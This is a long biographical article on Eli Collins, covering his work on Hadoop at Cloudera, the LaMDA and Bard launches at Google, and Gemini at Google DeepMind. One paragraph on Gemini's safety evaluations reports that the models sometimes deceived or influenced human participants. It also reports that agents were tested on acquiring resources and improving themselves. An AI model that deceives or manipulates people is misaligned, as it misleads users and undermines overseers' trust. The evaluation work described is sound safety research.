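# Eli Collins: from Hadoop engineer at Cloudera to product vice president at Google DeepMind

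## Engineer at VMware and Cloudera, then adviser at Accel (to 2018)

Eli Collins is an American software engineer and product executive. He worked on virtualization at VMware and then spent nearly a decade at Cloudera. Cloudera was built around Apache Hadoop, open-source software that stores very large datasets across many ordinary computers and processes them in parallel. In October 2018 the venture capital firm Accel announced him as an adviser. He then moved to Google, where he co-wrote the launch post for the chatbot Bard, and in April 2023 he became vice president of product at the newly formed Google DeepMind. In May 2025 he testified about AI training data.

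Bard and its successors run on large language models. These are neural networks that can write and answer questions because they were trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They read text in units called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Collins came to language models from systems software, the layer between applications and the machines they run on.

### Education and VMware

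Collins has a bachelor's degree in computer science from New York University and a master's from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to the biography in InfoQ's *Eli Collins on Hadoop* (2012). Ping Li (2018), in *Welcome, Eli Collins, Accel’s Technologist-in-Residence*, wrote that Collins dropped out of a PhD programme to join VMware. These accounts are compatible, because American computer science departments commonly award a master's degree to doctoral students who finish the coursework, including those who leave before writing a dissertation. Li does not name the university, but it was probably Wisconsin-Madison.

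At VMware he worked on the ESX hypervisor, software that runs beneath several operating systems and gives each a virtual machine, an imitation of a complete computer. An operating system such as Linux is designed to control a whole computer, including its memory, its disks, and the privileged processor instructions that ordinary programs may not use. When one of these systems attempts a privileged operation, the hypervisor intercepts it, produces the equivalent effect only inside that virtual machine, and lets the system continue. A company can then run many lightly used servers on one physical machine. An undated speaker biography on Meetup lists his work on ESX as processor virtualization and Linux.

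One patent from this period, *Intercepting subroutine return in unmodified binaries* (Adams and Collins, 2015), describes a way to observe a running program without altering its code. When a program calls a subroutine, the processor stores the address to return to afterwards. The method traps the call and replaces that address with an invalid one. The subroutine runs as usual, but when it finishes, the processor tries to jump to the invalid address and raises a fault. A custom fault handler then takes control, so the observing software detects exactly when the subroutine exits. VMware applied for the patent in May 2010. Apache's records place Collins at Cloudera by July of that year, so he had probably left VMware by the time it filed the application.

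### Why Hadoop existed and how it works

A hypervisor divides one computer among several operating systems. Hadoop does roughly the reverse and makes many computers usable as one store.

In Stanford eCorner's *Opportunities Abound in the Big Data Space* (2013), a conversation with Ping Li, Cloudera's co-founder Mike Olson explained where Hadoop came from. Companies used to keep their data in a relational database on the largest single server they could afford. Google wanted to index the whole web, and no single machine was big enough. Its engineers linked large numbers of cheap computers, spread the data across them and kept several copies of everything, because cheap computers fail. Google published the idea in research papers. Doug Cutting, an engineer with his own web-indexing project, read the first paper in 2004 and built an open-source version with Mike Cafarella. Yahoo, which wanted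 to compete with Google in search, assigned staff to the project, and Facebook followed.

Olson founded Cloudera in 2008 with three former employees of Facebook, Yahoo and Google to sell this technology to banks, insurers and hospitals. Accel supplied the first round of funding, and Li joined the board that October. Cutting joined the company in August 2009.

HDFS, the Hadoop Distributed File System, is the storage half of Hadoop. According to Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Architecture Guide*, it stores each file as a sequence of blocks, all the same size except the last, and replicates the blocks so that the file survives a machine failure. Machines called data nodes hold the blocks. A separate machine, the name node, keeps the directory of files and a record of which blocks make up each file and where they are stored, but not the files' contents.

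When Collins began at Cloudera, HDFS by default split files into 64 MB blocks and kept three copies of each. Cloudera's *Apache Hadoop HDFS Overview* still gives three copies as the standard setting. With these defaults, a 1 GB (1,024 MB) web server log becomes 16 blocks, stored as 48 block copies that take up 3 GB of disk. If a data node fails, the name node finds the blocks that now have only two copies and has other machines make a third.

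Copies also help with processing. Moving a large dataset across a network is slow, so Hadoop runs the program on the machines that store the data. According to the chapter on HDFS in The Architecture of Open Source Applications, each extra copy gives the scheduler another machine where a task can run beside its data.

Suppose an analyst wants the number of visits to each page in that 1 GB log. MapReduce, Hadoop's original processing system, starts up to 16 tasks, each on a machine that already holds the relevant block if possible. Each "map" task reads its own 64 MB and produces a list of pages and counts. The system then sends all the counts for a given page to the same "reduce" task, which adds them up. Only the lists cross the network. If a machine fails partway through, the scheduler repeats its task on another machine that has a copy of the block.

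Olson, who was selling the product, said that a query on 100 terabytes could return in minutes, and that ten times as many computers could run the same query on ten times as much data in the same time. The claim holds best for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as counting. Jobs whose pieces constantly need each other's results gain much less from extra computers.

### Committer, team lead and Chief Technologist

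Li called Collins an early employee of Cloudera. The earliest trace of his work there is a proposal for HDFS with a sample directory dated 22 September 2009, which puts his arrival in about the company's first year.

In *Symlinks Design Doc*, Collins proposed adding symbolic links to HDFS. These are small files that contain the path to another file or directory, so the same data can have several names. HDFS allowed each file only one path, and a directory tree could not extend beyond a single file system. With links, a user could keep a path such as /data/latest pointing at the newest day's data, or move an old directory to cheaper storage and leave a link in its place. Dhruba Borthakur had opened the request for this feature, which already had more than a dozen draft patches attached.

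Checking every path for links before every operation would slow the system by adding a network request, even for the great majority of files that have none. Collins proposed that the client software attempt the operation straight away. If the name node meets a link to another file system, it returns an error, and the client then asks for the link's target and tries again there. Two links that point at each other could trap the client in an endless loop, so the design limits how many links the client will follow.

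Apache Hadoop's change log credits the finished feature to "Eli Collins via Sanjay Radia", which in this notation means that Collins wrote the change and Radia, a committer, entered it into the shared code. Apache Hadoop's *make symlinks production-ready*, a later ticket that gathers the remaining work, is still open. A user of Cloudera's product learned in Cloudera Community's *Is hdfs symbolic link available?* that the feature was switched off.

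The Apache Software Foundation's board minutes for 21 July 2010 list Collins as the only new HDFS committer that quarter. At that point 198 people had contributed code to HDFS and 26 had the right to change it directly. A later Apache Hadoop change log shows that he entered his own correction to how data nodes report failed disks, so that they send the total number of failures instead of the latest increase. He also entered a change by his colleague Todd Lipcon that lets a restarting cluster wait until a minimum number of data nodes are running.

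In December 2010 he was one of six new members of Hadoop's project management committee (PMC), which votes on releases and new committers. Two months earlier the outgoing chair, the Yahoo engineer Owen O'Malley, had told the Apache Software Foundation's board that the tension between Cloudera and Yahoo was "past the breaking point". He accused Cloudera of abusing the Hadoop trademark in its product names and complained that the board had demanded a new chair after discussing it only with the director who worked for Cloudera. O'Malley was hardly neutral, but his successor, Ian Holsman, also listed the trademark question as an issue to address, for both Yahoo and Cloudera. By January 2012 the next chair, Arun Murthy, reported that the public argument between the vendors seemed to have died down.

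In October 2012 Collins proposed doubling Hadoop's default block size, which may be both his most widely felt change to Hadoop and one of his smallest. The default had been 64 MB "forever", he wrote in Apache Hadoop's *Increase the default block size*, while most of the clusters he worked with already used 128 MB or more. The patches he attached were 2 kilobytes at most. He committed the change on 18 October (Collins, 2012, *Revision 1399908*), and it reached users in version 2.1.0-beta.

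Under the new default, the 1 GB log has 8 blocks and 24 copies. It still fills 3 GB of disk, but the name node has less to track. Cloudera estimates that each file and each block takes about 150 bytes of the name node's memory, however many copies there are. The log therefore uses 17 × 150 = 2,550 bytes with the old blocks and 9 × 150 = 1,350 with the new ones. A million such files would need 2.55 GB of memory before the change and 1.35 GB after it. Larger blocks also mean fewer, longer processing tasks, so less time is spent starting them. However, the page count can now use at most 8 machines at once, down from 16. Administrators could restore the old block size with one line of configuration.

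At Cloudera he was mainly responsible for CDH, the company's packaged and tested distribution of Hadoop and related tools. These tools come from separate open-source projects with their own release schedules, so a company using them together needs compatible versions. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudera’s Bag of Hadoop Goodies Ships with CDH4* (2012) reported the public beta of the fourth version in April 2012, a year after the third. Besides HDFS and MapReduce, the package included the database HBase, Flume for collecting logs, Sqoop for moving data in and out of relational databases, and Oozie for scheduling jobs.

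Collins became Chief Technologist sometime between 2013 and August 2015, when he appeared on a podcast under that title. QCon New York's *Introducing Apache Hadoop*, a 2012 conference page, lists him as a lead on Cloudera's platform team, and InfoQ's *Building Applications using Apache Hadoop* (2013) lists him as the team's tech lead. The Meetup biography, written when he was Chief Technologist, describes him as having led the CDH team for the previous four years. He therefore did not hold both senior posts throughout his time at Cloudera, although Li wrote that he "served as Chief Technologist and Vice President for nearly a decade". The Org's *eli collins* gives his final position as Chief Technologist and Vice President in Engineering, but does not date the vice presidency.

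### The patent on data node fencing

An early HDFS cluster could lose several data nodes without losing a file, but it had only one name node, and if that stopped, nobody could reach any files. CDH4 added a standby name node that could take over automatically. This removed a single point of failure that theCUBE described as one of Hadoop's most glaring holes and an obstacle to using it for critical work.

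With a standby, two name nodes may issue commands at once. Apache Hadoop's *HDFS High Availability* calls this the split-brain scenario and requires administrators to set up "fencing", which shuts the old name node out of the shared storage. Fencing protects the cluster's records, but it does not stop a data node from acting on a command that the old name node has already sent or is still sending. Cloudera's *Data node fencing in a distributed file system*, US patent 9,753,954, deals with those commands and has an effective filing date of 14 September 2012. Patent Leaderboard's *Eli Collins* gives the grant date as 5 September 2017 and lists Todd Lipcon and Aaron Myers as co-inventors. Both were on Hadoop's PMC by the time of filing. The patent does not specify what each inventor contributed.

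In the patent's main example, a block has two copies, one on data node 1 and one on data node 2. A user asks to reduce the number of copies to one. Name node 1 orders data node 1 to delete its copy and then crashes, so name node 2 takes over. The two name nodes share a log of changes, but the log usually records only decisions about whole files, such as "reduce file X to one copy", and not which machine received the order to delete. Name node 2 therefore still counts two copies where there should be one and orders data node 2 to delete its copy, which leaves no copies of the block.

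Part of the remedy works on the data nodes. Entries in the shared log have increasing transaction numbers, so a name node that takes over and opens a new section of the log gets a higher number than its predecessor's. Data nodes regularly send each name node a short "heartbeat" message, and each reply includes the highest transaction number that name node has seen. When a data node receives a higher number from a different name node, it treats that name node as the one in charge. It acknowledges the change, sends a full list of its blocks, including any pending deletions, and from then on ignores commands from the old name node.

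When the new name node takes over, it marks every data node as untrusted and queues its deletion orders. It marks a data node as trusted once the acknowledgement and the list of blocks have arrived. It sends the deletions once every data node is either trusted or has been silent long enough to count as dead. In the example, data node 1's list shows that its copy is gone or about to be deleted, so name node 2 counts only one copy and does not delete it.

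The inventors also considered network faults and crashes. If a network fault cuts data node 1 off from name node 2, its list never arrives. Name node 2 eventually treats data node 1 as dead and stops counting its copy, so the copy on data node 2 survives. If data node 1 acknowledges the new name node and then crashes, it could reconnect to the old one when it restarts and carry out an outdated order. The patent therefore has data nodes save the acknowledgement to disk.

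This delays deletion, so surplus copies occupy disk space until enough data nodes have reported. The name node need not wait for the other machines if every machine that holds a particular block is already trusted, and it can delete all the copies immediately if the user wants the block gone altogether. Wasting disk space for a few hours is a sensible way to avoid the lasting harm of deleting a block's last copy.

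### Talks and interviews

Collins spoke often for Cloudera in these years, mostly to working programmers. InfoQ's *Cloudera Content* summarizes his 2012 interview with the site, which covered CDH4, the tasks that suit Hadoop, and how Hadoop and MapReduce compare with SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. The comparison mattered to Cloudera's customers because someone who knows SQL can get a total from a database with one line, whereas MapReduce originally required writing a program. Cloudera addressed this with Impala, an engine that runs SQL queries on data stored in Hadoop. Collins later presented Impala, standing in for another speaker, at the event for which Meetup published his biography.

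The abstract of his 2013 talk in QCon New York's *Building Modern Applications using Apache Hadoop* says that Hadoop was first used to process the data that applications leave behind, but was becoming a central part of the products themselves. A retailer, for instance, might first use Hadoop to study last month's sales and later use it to produce the recommendations that shoppers see.

Two years later he discussed how such systems were changing in the Software Engineering Daily episode *Cloudera Chief Technologist Eli Collins Discusses Streaming, Batch, Business, and Open-Source*, which focused on how enterprises use batch and stream processing together. Batch processing works through an entire stored dataset, as in the page count above. Stream processing handles each record as it arrives, which a bank needs to do to stop a fraudulent payment before it goes through. The bank might use both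 by finding patterns of fraud in years of stored transactions and then checking each new payment against them.

The conversation about open source covered Cloudera's policy and how large competitors manage to build software together, which Collins had seen up close during the quarrel with Yahoo. It also covered the limits of the idea, including whether the snack maker Frito-Lay should open-source its methods for making chips. His career advice, according to the programme's notes, is that career growth is about "optimizing for learning", which suggests comparing jobs by how much each would teach.

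### Accel

On 23 October 2018, Accel announced Collins's next post as Technologist-in-Residence, a new title at the firm. Li welcomed him "back to the Accel family", since Accel had backed Cloudera from the start. Collins was to advise companies Accel had invested in, evaluate new technologies, and advise on possible investments. Li named only one technology, cryptocurrency. He also expected Collins to help founders with the problems of growing an organisation, because Collins had watched VMware and Cloudera grow very fast.

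## Google Research and the launch of Bard (2018 to March 2023)

Collins joined Google between October 2018, when Li announced his post at Accel, and May 2021, when he was already a vice president there. The public record does not show exactly when he joined or what his first job there was.

His titles went from product to research and back. BigDATAwire's *Google’s ‘Breakthrough’ LaMDA Promises to Elevate the Common Chatbot* (2021) lists him as vice president for product management. He signed the Bard launch post in March 2023 as "VP, Research", and the Department of Justice later listed him as "VP of Product, DeepMind". The research title does not necessarily mean that he changed occupation. Sissie Hsiao, who signed the Bard post with him, was already Bard's vice president of product, so the two may have divided the project.

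### LaMDA

Collins's earliest documented work at Google is a May 2021 blog post introducing *LaMDA* (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a language model built for conversation. BigDATAwire credits the post to Collins and Zoubin Ghahramani, a research leader at the company. Google showed LaMDA that month at its annual developer conference, where the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was still in research and development, according to VentureBeat.

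Most chatbots of the time followed narrow scripts and failed when a user changed the subject. Google trained LaMDA on dialogue so that it could follow a conversation from one subject to another. LaMDA used the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017, to predict the next words from how the earlier ones relate to each other.

Collins and Ghahramani wanted replies to be sensible, specific, interesting and factually correct, and wrote that language models often struggle with facts. They illustrated the first two qualities with replies to someone who has just started guitar lessons. "That's nice" is sensible but would fit almost any remark, while a reply about a mother who loves to play her vintage Martin guitar is also specific.

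Eight months later, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described in *LaMDA* how Google measured these qualities. Collins was not a co-author. The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text.

Five paid raters judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a majority decided. Sensibleness alone is a poor measure, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it. To test safety, the researchers used prompts from conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. A reply passed if, on every safety rule, at least two of three raters saw no violation.

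For facts, they measured "groundedness" by taking the replies that make claims about the outside world and calculating the percentage whose claims an authoritative source supports. If 60 of 100 replies make such claims and raters find support for the claims in 45 of those 60, groundedness is 75%. A grounded reply can still be false if its source is wrong.

Before answering, LaMDA generates several candidate replies. The same model predicts how raters would judge each one, discards those that fall below a safety threshold, and ranks the rest by this score:

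3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the predicted probability that raters would say yes. Suppose "That's nice" gets 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, for a score of 3.00, and the reply about the vintage Martin gets 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, for a score of 3.90. The user sees the second reply, although the first is slightly more likely to make sense.

This formula does not favour true replies over plausible ones. The researchers therefore trained LaMDA to send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to revise its draft using the results. One of them asked it about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft included a claim that she had inspired the painter Miró, who was active until the late 1960s, although her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. The search results did not support this, and the final reply instead mentioned her work in Japanese flower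 arrangement, with a link to a museum's website.

With these tools, LaMDA reached 73.2% groundedness, the share of its replies with factual claims that known sources supported. It gave links in 65% of the replies that needed them. People with access to the same tools did far better. Making the model larger improved quality and groundedness but did little for safety without the additional training.

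### Pressure from ChatGPT

Google kept LaMDA mostly inside the company. In autumn 2021 it had still not decided which product would use the model first, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. The Washington Post included his account in its report on Bard's launch, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Employees told the newspaper that fear for Google's reputation had slowed the company down.

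OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity reportedly set off a "code red" at Google. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. In an example in Google's announcement, Bard got a fact wrong, and the company's share price fell 7% around the time of a demonstration on 8 February.

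Collins told The Washington Post that the recent excitement would not influence Google's plans. "We're pretty much marching down that path that we were on," he said, which meant working out how to deploy the technology responsibly at scale. Few outsiders agreed. *Google Invites Public To Test Drive Its AI Chatbot Bard* (Mello, 2023) quotes Rob Enderle, an industry analyst, as saying that Google was "in a panic". The dates favour Enderle's view that competition set the pace. Bard opened to the public twenty-two months after LaMDA's unveiling but less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Google may well have intended to release a chatbot all along, but ChatGPT very likely affected the timing.

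### The launch post

Google began giving the public access to Bard on 21 March 2023, through a waitlist open to people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called Bard "an early experiment" and suggested asking it for ways to read more books, a simple explanation of quantum physics, or an outline for a blog post.

Bard ran on what they described as a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA", which Google planned to replace with more capable models over time. They did not give its size. A smaller model generally needs less computing power for each reply, so the same machines can serve more people, though the replies are often somewhat worse.

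They described a language model as a "prediction engine" that picks one word at a time from those likely to come next. Always taking the most probable word would produce dull writing, so Google allowed some flexibility. Suppose that after "A good houseplant for beginners is the", a model gives "snake" a probability of 50%, "spider" 30% and "ZZ" 20%. It would recommend the snake plant every time if it always took the top word, but only about half the time if it drew words according to their probabilities. The word it picks also affects every word after it.

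Bard often offered a few drafts of its answer, and the user could pick one, ask a follow-up question or request another attempt. Hsiao and Collins did not explain how Bard produced the drafts, but running the same prompt several times with some randomness would be enough. The drafts were more useful for finding ideas than for checking facts, because they all came from one model and could repeat the same mistake. Greg Sterling, an analyst whom Mello interviewed, thought the drafts were also a hedge against criticism of Google.

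Hsiao and Collins warned that Bard could reproduce biases and stereotypes from its training data and could state false information confidently. Their example was a list of easy houseplants in which Bard gave the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. They also used Bard to outline and edit the post, and when they asked it for an ending, it reminded readers to drink water and eat vegetables.

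### Safeguards and the case for public feedback

Google capped the number of exchanges in each conversation, shortly after Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile towards some users in very long conversations. Collins told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that the cap was for safety and that Google would raise it over time. Google did not disclose the limit. It also switched off Bard's ability to write computer code, a feature ChatGPT already offered.

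Before the launch, the Bloomberg reporters tested Bard by asking how to make a bomb. It refused, but suggested learning about bombs through "legitimate channels, such as the library or the internet". Collins said the refusal was consistent with Google's fine-tuning, in which the model was trained further to reject questions on hateful, illegal or dangerous topics. Google had also run adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. Collins expected the company to learn more once the public began using Bard.

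This was also the main argument of the launch post. Hsiao and Collins wrote that Google had learned a lot from testing Bard, and that feedback from more people was "the next critical step" in improving it. In their experience, language models got better at predicting helpful responses as more people used them.

Public use changes a model only if developers collect conversations and ratings and then train on them. LaMDA's researchers trained on about 8,000 conversations for safety and 6,400 for quality. If a waitlist admits 10,000 people and each holds one conversation, it produces more conversations than the safety set, including questions that no tester thought to ask. However, the ratings may be worse. LaMDA's researchers gave their raters instructions and had several of them judge each reply, whereas a member of the public may approve of whatever looks right. Public feedback is therefore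 better evidence of whether people like an answer than of whether it is true. For example, someone who asks for easy houseplants and gets a good list will probably rate it highly even if one of the Latin names is wrong.

The waitlist and the cap on exchanges limited users' exposure to the errors that the public trial was meant to find. Mark Vena, another analyst in Mello's report, thought the waitlist made Bard look unready but was probably wise, because Google could fix faults gradually. Sterling said it also let Google control who had access and how people talked about Bard, but noted that technology companies often release products this way. Enderle doubted that Bard was ready. Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai told employees to expect a lot of feedback and promised to keep improving the product.

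### Accuracy, sources and the comparison with Search

The first tests produced many mistakes. When the Bloomberg reporters asked for tips for a birthday party on Mars, Bard advised getting a permit from NASA and approval from "the Martian government". Security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked Bard which side it would take in the US government's antitrust case against Google, and it chose the government. The answer embarrassed Google, but it was an opinion, not a factual error. Liedtke (2023), in *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, found that Bard answered some questions very well and got others wrong.

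Reports conflicted on whether Bard looked anything up. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), Bard, unlike Bing's chatbot, did not consult search results, and the model generated all the information. Bloomberg reported that Bard could draw on sources Google considered high-quality to give up-to-date answers. Hsiao and Collins wrote only that Bard was "grounded in Google's understanding of quality information", which could fit either account.

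LaMDA's researchers had relied on search to correct the model's drafts and to supply links. If the public version left out search, Google had released the model without its best protection against invented facts and with no sources to show readers.

Google responded that users could check Bard's answers themselves. A "Google it" button under each reply suggested queries and opened Search in a new tab. Google also advised users on its FAQ page to double-check Bard's responses, Smithsonian Magazine reported. These measures help someone who already suspects a mistake, but the incorrect name *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* looks plausible to anyone who does not know the right one.

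Collins and Hsiao repeatedly called Bard an experiment in their interview with The Washington Post. Hsiao described it as a "creative collaborator" that complemented Search. An executive had already told employees that Bard was "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). But at the demonstration on 8 February, another senior executive, Prabhakar Raghavan, had used it to answer the kind of questions people type into Search. The Washington Post found that staff were still unsure what Bard was for.

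The description suits a request for party ideas, where a poor suggestion does little harm. It fits less well with one use that Hsiao and Collins proposed, explaining quantum physics in simple terms, because a beginner would struggle to notice mistakes in the explanation.

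## Vice president of product at Google DeepMind: Gemini and media generation (April 2023 to May 2025)

### The merger

On 20 April 2023, a month after Bard opened to the public, Google merged its two best-known AI research groups into Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who already ran DeepMind, took charge of the new unit, and Collins became its vice president of product.

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it for $400 million in 2014, according to Time's *Google DeepMind Unveils Its Most Powerful AI Offering Yet*. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its founders spent years asking Google for more independence and reportedly tried to break away in 2017. The other group, Brain, was part of Google Research, and its members helped invent the Transformer, the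 network design used in LaMDA.

By 2023 the two groups were duplicating each other's work. While Google Research was developing LaMDA, DeepMind had built its own chatbot, Gopher, perhaps as early as December 2020. DeepMind's chief operating officer told Time that the company did not release Gopher because it often got facts wrong. DeepMind later started work on another ChatGPT competitor, codenamed Goodall, but reportedly dropped it to concentrate on Gemini, the model family it would build with Brain.

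Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told employees that the work needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. He also wanted to bring the researchers together with Google's computing power. The name Gemini is Latin for "twins". Jeff Dean, one of the project's technical leads, discussed that origin in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 interview transcribed by thetranscriptdesk.

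Hassabis placed Collins on his own leadership team. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had written the LaMDA post with Collins in 2021, joined the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu.

### A product head in a research laboratory

A head of product usually works out who will use a technology, what they need from it and what has to improve before release. At Google DeepMind, many of those users were other teams at Google, because most people would use Gemini through Bard, Search or an Android phone.

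*Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), the technical report on the first models, credits Collins as "Lead, Product" and defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project. The chatbot has a separate list of leads, with other people in charge of its product work and Sissie Hsiao as one of two program leads. Collins was therefore responsible for product on the models, and no longer on the chatbot he had helped launch nine months earlier. Dean and Oriol Vinyals set the technical direction. The credits do not show who chose the models' sizes or release dates, so neither decision can safely be attributed to Collins.

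The report does show the kind of problem the job involved. Different products needed different behaviour from the same model, so Google trained one variant for conversation in its chatbot and another for outside developers. Safety training also created a conflict, because a model that answers "I cannot help with that because it violates X policy" does no harm but does not help the user. The conflict continued after the first Gemini models. In 2026, for its article *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust*, Fast Company Middle East asked another of the laboratory's product vice presidents about the tension between safety and product quality.

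### Gemini 1.0

Google launched Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) described Ultra as the model for highly complex tasks, Pro for a wide range of tasks and Nano for phones. Bard began using Pro that day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. Nano went into Google's Pixel 8 Pro, where it summarised recordings and suggested replies to WhatsApp messages. Ultra was due early the next year.

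Nano came in two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google made them by distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, and stored each parameter in 4 bits. The larger version therefore took up about 1.6 GB. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, it would have needed 6.5 GB, more memory than many phones have available. Google did not disclose how many parameters Pro and Ultra had.

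Google's main technical claim was that Gemini was "natively multimodal", meaning that Google had trained a single model on text, images, audio and video together. Developers had usually trained separate components for different media and joined them, which loses any information that one component doesn't pass to the next. For example, if software transcribes a voice message before a language model reads it, a cheerful "fine" and an angry "fine" become the same word. Gemini takes in a video as a series of still frames, which can be placed among words in the same input.

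In the technical report's first example, a teacher has drawn a skier on a slope and a student has calculated the skier's speed at the bottom by hand. Gemini reads the messy handwriting, finds the step where the student went wrong and gives the correct calculation:

v = √(2 × 9.81 × 40) ≈ 28.01 m/s

Here 9.81 is the acceleration due to gravity and 40 is the height of the slope in metres. To mark the work, the model has to understand the problem as well as read the writing.

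Training Ultra also used chips in several data centres, and with that many machines some are always failing, a problem familiar from Collins's years with Hadoop. Engineers commonly save a model's progress to disk at intervals and restart from the last save. At this scale that would have wasted too much time, so the Gemini team kept extra copies of the model's state in memory and recovered from one of those. Useful work rose from 85% of the running time to 97% in the largest job. HDFS, Hadoop's file system, also relies on spare copies, but Gemini's credits name other people as the infrastructure leads.

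### The test results

Google announced that Ultra had beaten the best earlier results on 30 of 32 standard tests. The headline score was 90.04% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. That was just above the 89.8% scored by human experts and ahead of the previous best model's 86.4%.

Google's testing method helped raise the model's exam score. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning several times, for example 32. If enough of the attempts agreed on an answer, the researchers used it. Otherwise they used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. Pichai and Hassabis acknowledged that this produced significantly better results than the model's "first impression". Someone who asked a chatbot a question once would not necessarily have seen the same accuracy.

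The Gemini team also showed that a little extra training can raise a test score. Ultra scored 96.0% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, after a hundred extra training steps on web extracts that matched the test's own training set. The team measured 92.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4. They concluded that results depend on what is in the training data, and called for tests that have not leaked onto the web. On 150 recent problems from American mathematics competitions, which were less likely to have leaked, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of about three problems. Ultra was probably a little better than GPT-4 at many of these tasks, but the count of 30 out of 32 made the gap look wider than it was.

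These scores are now historical, because later models have replaced Ultra, as Curiosity's *Gemini Ultra 1.0* notes. Google released Ultra in February 2024 with a service called Gemini Advanced, the same month it renamed Bard as Gemini.

### What Collins said at the launch

"I am in awe of what it's capable of," Collins said of Gemini in *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023). He said Google had made "a ton of progress" on factuality and Gemini was its best model in that respect, but factuality was still "an unsolved research problem". He and Ghahramani had written much the same about language models in 2021.

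The journalist Casey Newton asked Collins whether Gemini had shown any capabilities that earlier models lacked. His answer was basically "stay tuned", according to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*. Newton then asked Hassabis, who expected some and said that testing Ultra was partly meant to find them. Collins may have been teasing a later announcement, but it is at least as likely that Google did not yet know.

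At the launch, Collins said Gemini had undergone "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model", according to Popular Science's *Google announces Gemini, its ‘multimodal’ answer to ChatGPT*. Pichai and Hassabis used almost the same words, so this was the company's prepared line. The claim compares Gemini only with Google's earlier models and describes how much testing Google did, not how well Gemini performed.

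The revised Gemini technical report, which uses the chatbot's new name, covers tests of Ultra and Gemini Advanced as well as Pro. Reassuringly, agents built on Pro and Ultra did not come close to succeeding at most tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves. Ultra could solve entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. In experiments with human participants, the models sometimes deceived or influenced people, though the results were mixed overall.

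Although Gemini was a single model trained on every medium, its safety training did not automatically carry over from one medium to another. Google had used text examples to train the model to handle harmful requests, and the Gemini team found that these did not work when a harmful request combined text with an image. The team had to create a new set of examples that included pictures.

Google held Ultra back while outside testers tried to provoke bad answers and its own staff refined the model with human feedback. Hassabis told Platformer that Ultra was "kind of in beta" during this period. Collins has not publicly explained the delay or the choice of February.

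Google disclosed little about what it had trained Gemini on. The report lists web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, but doesn't name any collection or give a total. Collins answered more specific questions about training data under oath in May 2025.

### The edited demonstration video

The launch soon drew criticism over a video. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had made the video by giving Gemini still images and typed prompts. It had also shortened the exchanges. The video appeared to show the model watching a person draw, do a magic trick and hold up objects, and replying aloud in real time as the person talked to it.

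The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compared the scenes with Google's written account. In one, the person squeezes a rubber duck, it squeaks, and Gemini recognises the material, but Google had shown the model a picture of the duck and then told it in writing that the duck squeaked. In another, Gemini seems to invent a game in which the player guesses a country from clues, but Google had supplied the rules and examples of a right and a wrong answer.

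Google replied that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and was meant to inspire developers. According to Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, Hsiao went further on stage at a Fortune conference on 11 December. "The video is completely real," she said, adding that Google had shortened parts of it and disclosed this. TechCrunch wrote that the video "isn't real". DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, called the demonstrations and metrics impressive but misleadingly presented.

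The critics had the better case, although Google did publish the method in a blog post on the same day and the model did produce the answers. A model watching live video has to identify the squeak as relevant, and in Google's test a person had already done that. Viewers also could not check the result, because Bard ran on Pro, which Robison described as roughly equal to the older GPT-3.5. Nothing on record connects Collins to making or defending the video.

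### Veo, Imagen, Lyria and Flow

From 2024, Collins's public announcements were mostly about models that generate media. Google introduced Veo, which makes video, and Imagen 3, which makes still images, at its developer conference in May 2024. Reframed's *Google unveils Veo for HD video, Imagen 3 for photorealistic images* quotes him, as "Vice President of Product Management", on how closely Veo's videos match a user's creative vision. The quotation closely resembles a sentence in Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, so he probably signed or co-signed that announcement.

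Veo could produce high-definition clips longer than a minute and could follow prompts that used film terms such as "timelapse". Google first offered it to selected creators through a waitlist, much as it had introduced Bard. The filmmaker Donald Glover tried it on a project. Imagen 3 was better than Google's earlier models at producing legible text in images, a common weakness of image generators.

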